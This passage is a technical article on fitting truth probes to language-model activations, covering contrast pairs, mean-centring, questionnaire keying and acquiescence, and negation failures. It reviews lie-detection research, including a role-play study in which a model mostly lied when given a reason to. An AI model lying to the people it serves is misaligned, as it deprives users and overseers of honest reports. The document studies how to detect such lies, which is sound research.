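Centring also preserves interactions with truth. If we add the term cds·k, where the vector k stands for a truth signal that changes with d, the difference within a cluster becomes 2c(g + d·k). This averages to zero over a balanced cluster, so centring does not change it. The truth direction is g + k in one cluster and g − k in the other. If k is longer than g, these directions are roughly opposite, and a probe fitted to both clusters together will follow k, getting one cluster right and the other wrong. The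 anti-capitalist Alice example shows this pattern. Laurito and colleagues accept that their method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Clustering can also remove the truth signal. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues say seems to hold in practice but may need more study. In the algebra, the average contains c·b. For film reviews, c is the sentiment of the review, which a language model very likely represents whatever word follows the review. If the clusters split along b, every question in a cluster has the same right answer, and centring removes all of the truth signal, as in the 100/0 row of the imbalance table. Even when the split is random, centring a cluster of n pairs removes 1/n of the truth variance on average, or a fifth for clusters of five, the smallest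 size the researchers allowed.

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on some of their harder datasets in 2026 and kept their conclusion that none of the methods handles strong distractors reliably. Cluster normalisation works best when the distractor splits the pairs into clean groups and is unrelated to the right answer. A researcher who already knows of such a distractor can get the same effect more safely by sorting the pairs by hand and balancing yes and no within each group.

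## How questionnaires separate agreement from content

Balancing yes and no within each group of pairs is a remedy questionnaire designers have used on people since at least the 1950s. Psychologists also have a simple model of what goes into an answer. If we apply it to a probe, we find that yes-saying can take two forms, and that the usual way of scoring a contrast pair removes only one of them.

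### Response sets and keying

In 1946 the psychologist Lee Cronbach gave the name "response set" to any habit or temporary disposition that makes people answer an item differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* describes a dozen of them, including guessing when in doubt, favouring the extreme ends of a rating scale, and acquiescence, or yes-saying. According to Messick, acquiescence operates mainly when people lack knowledge or are unsure of their answer.

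Cronbach showed in 1942 that acquiescence makes the true items on a true–false exam less informative about knowledge and the false items more informative. Suppose the exam has ten true statements and ten false ones, and a student who knows nothing marks them all "true". This student gets all ten true statements right, just like the best student in the class, so those items don't distinguish the two. On the false statements, the student who knows nothing scores zero and the best student scores ten.

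Attitude and personality questionnaires have no right answers, so their designers use keying to separate agreement from content. An item is forward-keyed if agreeing with it counts towards the trait and reverse-keyed if agreeing counts against it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a yes-sayer, who agrees regardless of content, agrees with both.

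### Half the difference and half the sum

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the model as

response = m + k·(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the response scale and k is the keying, +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The person's trait level is θ, and b is the person's acquiescence, which is negative for someone who habitually disagrees. The last term, ε, is random error on the single item, and it mostly averages out over many items. Ignoring it, the person's mean response is F = θ + b on the forward-keyed items and R = 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones. Adding and subtracting the two means separates the unknowns:

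content: θ − m = (F − R)/2

acquiescence: b = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. Someone with means of 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones gets (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 0.4 for content and (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8 for acquiescence. They are slightly above the midpoint on the trait and have a strong tendency to agree. The forward-keyed items alone would have put them 1.2 above the midpoint, three times the content score.

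Ordinary scoring of a balanced scale gives the same result. Reversing the 3.4 turns it into 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, and the average of 4.2 and 2.6 is 3.4, again 0.4 above the midpoint. If the scale is not balanced, some acquiescence stays in the score. With a share p of reverse-keyed items, the score's distance from the midpoint is

(θ − m) + (1 − 2p)·b

If a third of the items are reverse-keyed, the same person scores 0.4 + 0.27 = 0.67. Reverse-keying a few items therefore reduces the effect, but only equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items remove it completely.

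### A contrast pair as a two-item scale

CCS scores a question in the same way. Its averaged prediction, ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], can be rearranged as

0.5 + [p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]/2

which is the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1 plus half the difference between a forward-keyed item and a reverse-keyed one. The question takes the place of the respondent, and the two texts take the place of the items. If the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.7 to the "No" text, the content is 0.1 and the averaged prediction is 0.6. Half the sum is 0.8, so the score sets aside 0.3 of yes-saying.

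The consistency loss equals 4b², which is 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 in this example. CCS therefore penalises this kind of yes-saying during fitting and removes any that remains when it scores the question.

The analogy breaks down because respondents choose their own answers, whereas in a contrast pair the researcher supplies the answer and the probe rates the finished text. The probe can show acquiescence by rating both texts as true, which produces the 0.3 in the example. It can also prefer any text that contains the word "Yes". If it gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.1 to the "No" text for every question, half the sum is 0.5, so the formula gives zero acquiescence, but the averaged prediction is 0.9 regardless of the question. The half-difference, which should reflect only content, then includes the preference for the word.

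Removing the answer word's contribution takes a second round of keying, across questions with opposite right answers. In the toy case from the first section, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations was 12 for "Are cats mammals?" and 8 for "Are cats reptiles?". Half the difference between these is 2, the contribution of truth, and half their sum is 10, the contribution of the answer word. Mean-centring removes the answer word's contribution from a whole dataset at once, provided that yes and no are right equally often. A probe needs both the first correction and this one, because neither can replace the other.

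### When reversed items misbehave

The formulas assume that the trait affects both kinds of item equally strongly and that acquiescence is the same on both. If the trait moves answers to the reverse-keyed items only half as much, someone with 0.8 of content and no acquiescence has means of 3.8 on the regular items and 2.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. The formulas then give 0.6 for content and 0.2 for acquiescence, instead of 0.8 and 0.

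In a more extreme case, a respondent overlooks the reversal altogether and answers "I am not satisfied with myself" as if the "not" were missing. Both means are then 3.8, so the estimated content is zero and the estimated acquiescence is 0.8. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues made the same error by ranking negated statements by the truth of the base proposition. A high half-sum can therefore come from misread negation as well as from yes-saying, and the two problems need different fixes.

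How often people give such answers depends heavily on the questionnaire and the detection method. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), from IEA, the organisation behind the international school study TIMSS, reports that earlier studies flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposed items too similarly.

In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert try to separate three causes of the bias. Acquiescence affects which response people choose, carelessness affects how they read the item, and confirmation bias affects what they remember. For example, a question about being talkative brings talkative moments to mind, and these influence the answers to later items.

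In their first study, 306 British adults rated four self-esteem items, two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed, on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured acquiescence separately, as average agreement with 48 unrelated statements about topics such as fashion and shopping. They also varied the layout, so that some people saw the two kinds of item alternating, some saw them in separate blocks, and some saw them scattered through the questionnaire.

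A model with self-esteem as the only common influence fitted the answers very badly. People who agreed more with the unrelated statements also agreed more with both kinds of self-esteem item, to the same degree in every layout. After accounting for this, the remaining inconsistency had a variance of 0.10 when the items were scattered, 0.17 when they alternated and 0.37 when they came in blocks. That pattern suggests carelessness, since people may stop reading closely when similar items come together, but the study did not measure carelessness directly. The answers also showed confirmation bias. People whose first item was reverse-keyed reported self-esteem about 0.3 points lower, whatever the layout. Even so, self-esteem accounted for most of the variation in the answers.

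Reversed items also tend to form a factor of their own, meaning that they correlate with each other more strongly than the trait alone would explain. Some researchers have taken this as evidence that positive and negative self-esteem are two separate traits. Weijters and colleagues say that ignoring the wording risks such conclusions, and cite supporting work by H. W. Marsh from 1986 and 1996. Marsh found that a factor based on the reversed items was substantially correlated with reading achievement among fifth-graders, which suggests that the factor is probably not a second kind of self-esteem. The usual remedy is a statistical model with a method factor for the wording.

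"Reversed" can also mean several things. In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters distinguish errors caused by reversal relative to the other items, by negation ("I am not happy"), and by a core concept that is the opposite of the usual one ("I am sad"). Similarly, in contrast pairs, "Cats are not mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" are both false, but only the first tests whether the model handles "not".

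Researchers disagree about whether reversed items are worth using. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, argue that reversing items is probably never a good way to handle response bias. Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, recommend keeping them but using them cautiously. They may disagree partly because they have different purposes in mind. Reversing an item may do little to stop a yes-sayer from agreeing, but the half-sum only requires the yes-sayer to agree with both versions. The case for reversal is even stronger for probes, because a model doesn't get bored and the researcher can run every text in a fresh context, though misread negation remains a problem.

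### Whether acquiescence matters at all

In 1965 Leonard Rorer published a well-known attack on the idea of response styles, "The great response-style myth". Ray (2005) opposes Rorer's view but reports its main argument in *Acquiescent Response Tendency*. Different measures of acquiescence often hardly correlate with each other, so a person who says yes on one test may not do so on the next. If acquiescence isn't a general trait, the argument goes, it can't be much of a problem.

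Ray replied that the measures do sometimes correlate, but that nobody can tell in advance when they will. His own attempts to predict it had failed. So it is prudent to always use balanced scales, which can both detect acquiescence and correct for it. A more basic reply is that the formula doesn't require b to be a stable trait. If people say yes regardless of content on one questionnaire, their scores on it are wrong, even if they would answer differently on another day.

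Milton Rokeach, whose widely used dogmatism scale had only forward-keyed items, also objected that agreeing with two opposed statements doesn't prove acquiescence, because people can find something to agree with in both. Ray accepted this but pointed out that it is no defence of the scale. If respondents don't see the two statements as opposed, the items don't measure what their author intended, and only a balanced scale would reveal the problem.

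Others found that the size of the effect depends on the test. Peabody (1966), in *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, concluded that agreement was a major factor on authoritarianism scales but not on the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory. The items on the authoritarianism scales were ambiguous and all scored in one direction. Peabody interpreted acquiescence as a tendency to agree when uncertain, and Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, notes that psychologists originally saw it in much the same way. Damarin and Messick, in *Response Styles as Personality Variables*, found evidence that the measures of any single style reflect more than one disposition, which helps to explain Rorer's low correlations. Rorer seems to have been right that acquiescence is not one general trait, but it may still affect scores on a particular test.

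The correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means gives a simple test. Across a group of people, the trait pushes the two means apart and acquiescence pushes them the same way. If the two are independent, the covariance of F and R is the variance of acquiescence minus the variance of the trait. Dividing by the sum of the two variances gives the correlation ρ, and acquiescence's share of the variance is then

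(1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that people differ only in the trait, +1 means that they differ only in acquiescence, and 0 means that the trait and acquiescence contribute equally to the variance.

Ray applied this kind of test to data from 1972, when 177 students at an Australian university filled in a balanced version of the dogmatism scale. The correlation was −0.34 among first-year students, −0.37 in the second year and −0.51 in the third. By the formula, acquiescence's share fell from about a third to a quarter, though random error inflates both figures. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a scale's items agree with each other, also fell, from 0.83 to 0.72. More coherent attitudes should have raised alpha, so Ray concluded that only a decline in acquiescence could explain both changes. This conclusion is too strong, because the three groups had only 51 to 74 students each and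 the fall in alpha was not statistically significant.

### What language models answer

Language models also give biased answers to yes/no questions, but their bias isn't simply the human tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on nine classification tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. A neutral version of each question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the first option was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it.

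In English, when the neutral question was changed to a plain yes/no question, the models chose the second option, now expressed as "no", 31% to 203% more often. With "Do you disagree?", "no" means the first option, yet four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

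The comparison for "Do you disagree?" is questionable. A model that stuck to its neutral choices would say "no" there as often as it had chosen the *first* option. For Llama-3.1-8B that would be 2,915 times out of 3,394, and it said "no" only 1,390 times. The neutral question also named the first option first, so a preference for whatever comes first may have inflated that count. The "agree" and "disagree" versions avoid the neutral baseline altogether, because they form a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. Applying the balanced-scale formulas to Braun's English counts gives this:

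| Model | "Yes" to "agree?" (%) | "Yes" to "disagree?" (%) | Content (points) | Yes-saying (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 59.0 | +4.1 | +13.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 41.7 | 78.4 | −18.3 | +10.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75.3 | 52.7 | +11.3 | +14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.0 | 92.1 | −27.0 | +15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 | 56.5 | −7.4 | −0.9 |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", the opposite of Braun's conclusion, and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. Misreading could account for some of this. A model that read "disagree" as "agree" would answer both versions alike, and if it mostly said "yes" it would look like a yes-sayer. That could explain the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, but not those for Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B, which mostly said "no" to the "agree" version and would have looked like naysayers. The same calculation gives yes-saying for all five models in Polish,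 by 3.5 to 31 points, and a mixed result in German.

*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025), a cognitive science study, used questions whose correct answers were half yes and half no, so any surplus of either word in a model's answers is bias. It tested 16 open-weight models from four families, all now old. One dataset asked about properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, and the other gave a sentence of context before each question. With no instructions or worked examples, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the first dataset, but three leaned towards "no" on the second. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed the direction in some cases. On average, instruction-tuned models were less biased than their base versions.

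Bhatt and Ivanova then tried two corrections. The general one subtracted a model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured without any question, but it often overcorrected. The specific one measured the average gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 80% of a dataset, then corrected the remaining 20% by subtracting half the gap from "yes" and adding half to "no". (The printed instructions reverse the signs, which would double the bias.) This brought the average bias close to zero and raised accuracy by 1% to 7%. The specific correction is mean-centring applied to a model's answers instead of its activations, and it too needs the right answers to be balanced between "yes" and "no". Both results fit Rorer's observation about people that a bias measured in one place is a poor guide to the bias in another, so a researcher has to measure it on the data in question.

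Earlier models often agreed with both an item and its opposite. Sühr and colleagues, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found this with pairs such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Meyer and colleagues measured the pattern on a much larger scale. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, ten of them proprietary models available in spring 2026, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Each model saw each item in a fresh context. The correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means were as follows:

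| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item, but without them the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Leaving out the reversed items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so misread negation doesn't explain the result either. Among the open-weight models, bias declined only slightly with size. The proprietary models were less biased, matching the typical person on two of the five traits.

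These percentages describe differences between models. They don't mean that 81% to 90% of any one model's answer is bias, since the share would also be high if all the models had nearly the same personality. Many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", may have no true answer for a language model, and Messick and Peabody expected acquiescence to be strongest when respondents are uncertain. A question about mammals has a right answer that the model probably learned in training, so the bias may well be smaller. Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, which doesn't look like a general tendency to agree.

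Meyer and colleagues also show that an unbalanced test can make a model appear to have a coherent trait. Across 29 questionnaires and choice tasks, they compared the share of reverse-keyed items with the test's internal consistency (alpha). On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models reached alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally read as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, alpha fell to around zero or below. The same happened when the answers were choices between lotteries labelled A and B, so the problem also occurs without words like "agree". Contrast pairs that use "choice 1" and "choice 2" need balancing as much as those that use "Yes" and "No".

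Keying, however, removes only biases that don't depend on the direction of the item, and some biases do. Most people would rather keep their cool than worry, so a respondent who wants to look good disagrees with the first neuroticism item and agrees with the second, as a calm person would. The half-difference counts this as content. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports such a bias in models of that time, with GPT-4's answers shifting by 1.2 human standard deviations. Reversing all the questions reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Plausibility causes the same problem in contrast pairs. If the true answer is nearly always the more plausible one, balancing "Yes" and "No" doesn't separate truth from plausibility.

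## Building a balanced set of statements and answers

A balanced fitting set independently varies whether the base proposition is true, whether the statement affirms or negates it, and which answer word follows. If every statement in the set is affirmative, a probe that ignores "not" does as well on it as one that tracks truth, even with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

### Eight texts for one fact

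This section uses three variables, each coded as +1 or −1. The variable b is the truth of the base proposition, p is the polarity of the statement (+1 if affirmative, −1 if negated), and s is the answer word, as before. The notation p(x) still means a probe's output. Every text opens with the question "Is this statement true?"

| Statement and answer | b | p | s | Truth (bps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
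| Cats are mammals. Yes. | + | + | + | + |
| Cats are mammals. No. | + | + | − | − |
| Cats are not mammals. Yes. | + | − | + | − |
| Cats are not mammals. No. | + | − | − | + |
| Cats are reptiles. Yes. | − | + | + | − |
| Cats are reptiles. No. | − | + | − | + |
| Cats are not reptiles. Yes. | − | − | + | + |
| Cats are not reptiles. No. | − | − | − | − |

The truth of the full text is the product bps, because "not" and "No" each reverse it and two reversals cancel. A constant and seven effects can describe any set of scores on these eight texts:

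| Effect | It is +1 when |
|---|---|
| b | the base proposition is true, whatever the rest of the text |
| p | the statement has no "not" |
| s | the answer is "Yes" |
| bp | the statement is true, so the right answer is yes |
| bs | the answer would be right if "not" were missing |
| ps | "Yes" follows an affirmative statement or "No" a negated one |
| bps | the answer is right, so the full text is true |

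Each effect is +1 on four texts and −1 on the other four, and any two effects have the same value on exactly four texts. A probe that tracks only one of the first six therefore classifies half of the texts correctly. Multiplying each of a probe's eight scores by an effect's value and averaging the products measures how strongly the probe follows that effect.

The two halves of a contrast pair differ only in s, so b, p and bp cancel when one half is subtracted from the other. Mean-centring then removes s, leaving bs, ps and bps. Centring the affirmative and negated statements separately also removes ps. However, bs and bps both average zero within each group, so no centring of this kind can separate them.

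"No" is an ambiguous reply to a bare negated statement in English, since someone who hears "Cats are not reptiles" can say "No" to agree. The opening question makes the intended reading clearer. Each category word also has to appear in both true and false propositions. If "reptiles" occurs only in false ones, a probe can infer b from that word alone, so the set needs "Snakes are reptiles" and "Snakes are mammals" as well. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for statements about cities by sampling each country for the false statements as often as it occurred in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

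In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) probed the last token of pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", with and without a final full stop. With a full stop, the last token is the same in both halves, so the AUROC before the first layer must be exactly 0.5. Without one, it averaged 0.534 across six models, because the probe was picking up the difference between the words "star" and "planet" themselves. Leaving out the full stop also made truth look as if it lay along a single direction in every model. Putting a full stop after "Yes" or "No" allows the same check on the eight texts. All eight should also stay together when the researcher divides the data, so that the probe is not fitted on facts that appear in the test set.

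### What a probe can hide when "not" is missing

Without the negated statements, p is always +1, so b equals bp, s equals ps, and bs equals bps. Statisticians call this aliasing: two labels agree on all the fitting data, so nobody can tell from that data which one a probe has learned. Other gaps create other aliases. For example, if a researcher uses only true base propositions and their negations, b is always +1. Then bps equals ps, and a probe can get every text right by checking whether the answer is "No" exactly when the statement contains "not".

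Take a probe whose score is

0.6·bps + 0.8·bs.

On affirmative statements the two terms are equal, and on negated ones they have opposite signs:

| Statements | Score of true texts | Score of false texts |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Negated | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The AUROC is 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. Pooling all eight texts gives 0.75, which hides the reversal and makes the probe look mediocre, so a researcher should report the two polarities separately. Even then, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score changes the two AUROCs to 0.98 and 0.39, and the second could be mistaken for poor performance on negated statements rather than a reversal. Averaging the products as described above still recovers the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, apart from sampling error.

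### Probes that failed on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found such failures in two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, an early open model. They used statements without an answer word, for which truth is bp and its rival is b.

Azaria and Mitchell designed the first probe, a small neural network, and trained it on labelled statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained their copy on affirmative statements about several topics, then tested it on affirmative statements about a topic it had not seen and on their negations. They then added the affirmative test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about another topic. The table gives accuracy in percent at three layers, counted from the end of the model.

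| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts, affirmative | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Science facts, negated | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| The same, after adding other negated statements | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies, affirmative | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Companies, negated | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| The same, after adding other negated statements | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

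Five of the six first results on negated statements are below chance, as expected if the probes follow b somewhat more than bp. Levinstein and Herrmann found the weak recovery after the extra training surprising and took it as evidence that the original probes had not found a representation of truth. But the extra training used far more affirmative statements than negated ones. For the science facts, they added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so b still agreed with the label on roughly 97% of the data, and learning the effect of "not" could improve a probe's fit only slightly.

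The second method was CCS, with each contrast pair made of a statement and its negation. This has an advantage over pairing "Yes" with "No" because the base proposition is the same in both halves, so b drops out of their difference. A linear method that works on the differences therefore can't pick up b in place of truth. The halves now differ in polarity instead of the answer word, and centring should remove the effect of polarity.

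The CCS probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the minimum because the probe's sign can be flipped. At the last layer, the probe was detecting "not". Its output averaged 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true. At the eighth layer from the end, it had found some other feature, and its accuracy was 50.2%. These figures come from a network with a hidden layer of 100 units, which helps to explain how the probe could detect "not" after centring. Centring gives the two groups the same average but not the same spread or shape, and a non-linear probe can use the remaining differences. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similarly poor accuracy from the other variants they tried, so the hidden layer is probably not the full explanation.

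They also argued, as Farquhar and colleagues later did, that consistency alone can't identify truth. Their example was a probe for "true and commonly believed", which is just as consistent under negation as a probe for truth. The eight texts don't solve this problem either, because if b stood for "most people believe it" instead of "it is true", every row of the table would be the same wherever popular belief is correct. Crossing polarity and answer word separates truth from effects of form, but to separate truth from popular belief, a researcher has to include facts that most people get wrong.

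### Training on both polarities

Marks and Tegmark proposed that probes fail on negated statements because the model may also represent a feature they call "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. This feature correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements like "Beijing is in China" and negatively in negated ones like "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on affirmative statements would learn this feature along with truth. They proposed adding the negated statements to the training data, which removes the correlation between the feature and the label even though it adds no new facts.

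Marks and Tegmark tested this on three sizes of LLaMA-2, with short statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the order of numbers. Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised better to other datasets than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone. Most of the gain came from negated statements about Spanish words, as the explanation predicts. Training on "larger than" together with "smaller than" also helped, although neither dataset resembles the others in form. However, on the largest model, a probe that used the direction from the average false statement to the average true one did poorly when trained on city statements and their negations, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

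Close association may be little more than text probability. In the largest model, a statement's truth correlated with its log-probability at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words, but at −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is "France", which makes the sentence false. Text probability therefore behaves much like b. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in ordinary text. These probes did well on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated, so a probe for likely text can't account for all the truth probes' results.

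Besides measuring accuracy, they changed the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model would then label a false statement "TRUE", or a true one "FALSE". A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model treats the altered statement like one with the opposite truth value. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from affirmative city statements scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for the reverse. Adding the negated statements raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.97. For the number statements, adding the opposites made the effect much weaker, with the false-to-true score falling from 0.71 to 0.26.

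The experiment shows that the model uses something along these directions, but it can't show whether that something is truth or b. It tried to change labels only for affirmative statements, so the two were confounded. The direction for likely text also scored 0.70 for turning false into true, which fits this reading. Repeating the experiment on negated statements would separate truth from b, since a shift along b should push their labels the wrong way.

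### Two directions, one of them for the base proposition

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, measured the two features directly. They took statements on six topics, from cities to chemical symbols, wrote a negated version of each, and read the activation at the final full stop in layer 12 of an instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. They then fitted the regression

a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

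Here a is the activation, and μ is the average activation for all statements of the same topic and polarity. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative, but lower if they are negated. Ordinary least squares gives both vectors in one step.

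The label of t_P has a simpler description. For bare statements, τ is bp, so τp is bp·p. Since p is +1 or −1, p² is 1, and what remains is b. The polarity-sensitive direction is the direction for the truth of the base proposition. Its name suggests a modified kind of truth, but it represents whether cats are mammals, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The regression becomes

a = μ + bp·t_G + b·t_P.

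This explains how a probe fitted to affirmative statements can fail. For those statements bp and b are equal, so true and false ones differ along

t_A = t_G + t_P.

For negated statements b is −bp, and they differ along

t_N = t_G − t_P.

A probe that points along t_A gives a negated statement, apart from a constant, the score

bp·(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = bp·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe ranks negated statements correctly, though less clearly than affirmative ones. If the vectors are equally long, every negated statement gets the same score and the probe is at chance. If t_P is longer, the ranking reverses. The probe in the example above has the same structure, with squared lengths of 0.6 and 0.8. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark had seen the directions for cities and negated cities point opposite ways in early layers, then lie at right angles, then line up. The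 formula predicts this pattern if t_G grows relative to t_P from layer to layer.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics left out of the fitting. Accuracy along t_G was high for both polarities. Accuracy along t_P was high for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones, as it must be for a direction that follows b. They also averaged the activations of true and false statements within each dataset and ran PCA on the averages. The first component explained about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements alone. When negated statements were added, the first two components together explained more than 60%. The first of these two had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G and the second had one of 0.93 with t_P, where 1 means the same direction, so the two vectors aren't just a product of the regression formula.

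Statements joined with "and" or "or" added no third large component, but the activations had some further structure. After removing t_G and t_P from the activations, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, presumably with a feature specific to that topic. They therefore recommend using the same number of statements for each topic.

From t_G they built a classifier, TTPD, for "training of truth and polarity direction". It also finds a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, because the best dividing line between true and false differs slightly between the two. It multiplies the truth score by the square root of the number of tokens, to offset a weakening of the signal in longer texts, and fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. They compared it with an ordinary logistic regression on the whole activation and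 with CCS on pairs of a statement and its negation. All three saw both polarities. The accuracies in the first version of the paper are:

| Test | TTPD (%) | Logistic regression (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, both polarities | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Statements joined with "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95 | 79 | 73 |

On new topics, plain logistic regression does as well as the purpose-built method. Both use a balanced training set, which seems to matter more than the choice of classifier. CCS scored 82.3%, far better than the near-chance results Levinstein and Herrmann got with the same kind of pair on an older model and less uniform statements. However, the CCS score varied by 5.6 points between runs.

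The last row needs more caution. Bürger and colleagues gave the model 26 role-play situations, each with two versions, one that gave it a reason to lie and one that didn't, and used the 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly honest. The model mostly lied when it had a reason to, so a detector of reasons to lie would also have scored well. Only six honest replies came from situations with a reason to lie. TTPD classified 90% of these correctly on average, which is encouraging but is based on very few replies.

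Adding opposites, such as "larger than" and "smaller than", is also no substitute for adding statements with "not". In this model, true and false statements such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated along t_G but not along t_P, as if they had no polarity. In LLaMA-2-13B, however, Marks and Tegmark had found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. A probe meant to handle both negations and opposites therefore needs to be tested on both.

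### Which models keep one direction across negation

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in LLaMA2-13B, Gemma-7B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. That doesn't settle how long t_P is compared with t_G in a given model, and hence whether a probe trained on affirmative statements will survive "not". Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this with eight Llama models. For each of the same six topics, they trained on the affirmative statements and tested on the negated ones, using four kinds of probe. The probes generalised on the following number of topics:

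| Model | Topics passed, of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the kind of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that the negation failures come from the model, not the probing method, and that less capable models lack a consistent truth direction. The first conclusion seems right with respect to the choice of classifier. As a control, they also ran the probes on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so the direction was not an artifact of the probes.

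The second point is overstated. A pass required only an AUROC above 0.5, so a direction that ranked statements barely better than chance counted as consistent. By the formula above, an AUROC over 0.5 shows that t_G is longer than t_P, not that t_P is small. A failure doesn't show that t_G is missing either, because t_G may be present but shorter than t_P, and training on affirmative statements alone can't reveal it.

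For example, Vicidomini's study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, wrote each fact in four forms, affirmative or negated and true or false, and used different facts for fitting and testing. A direction fitted on affirmative statements (t_A) had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Bao and colleagues would count the second score as a clear failure. The general direction (t_G), fitted on both polarities, reached 0.954 on the same negated statements, so the model did have a usable truth direction. The cosine between t_A and the direction from negated statements (t_N) was −0.415. If t_G and the polarity direction (t_P) are at right angles, t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G.

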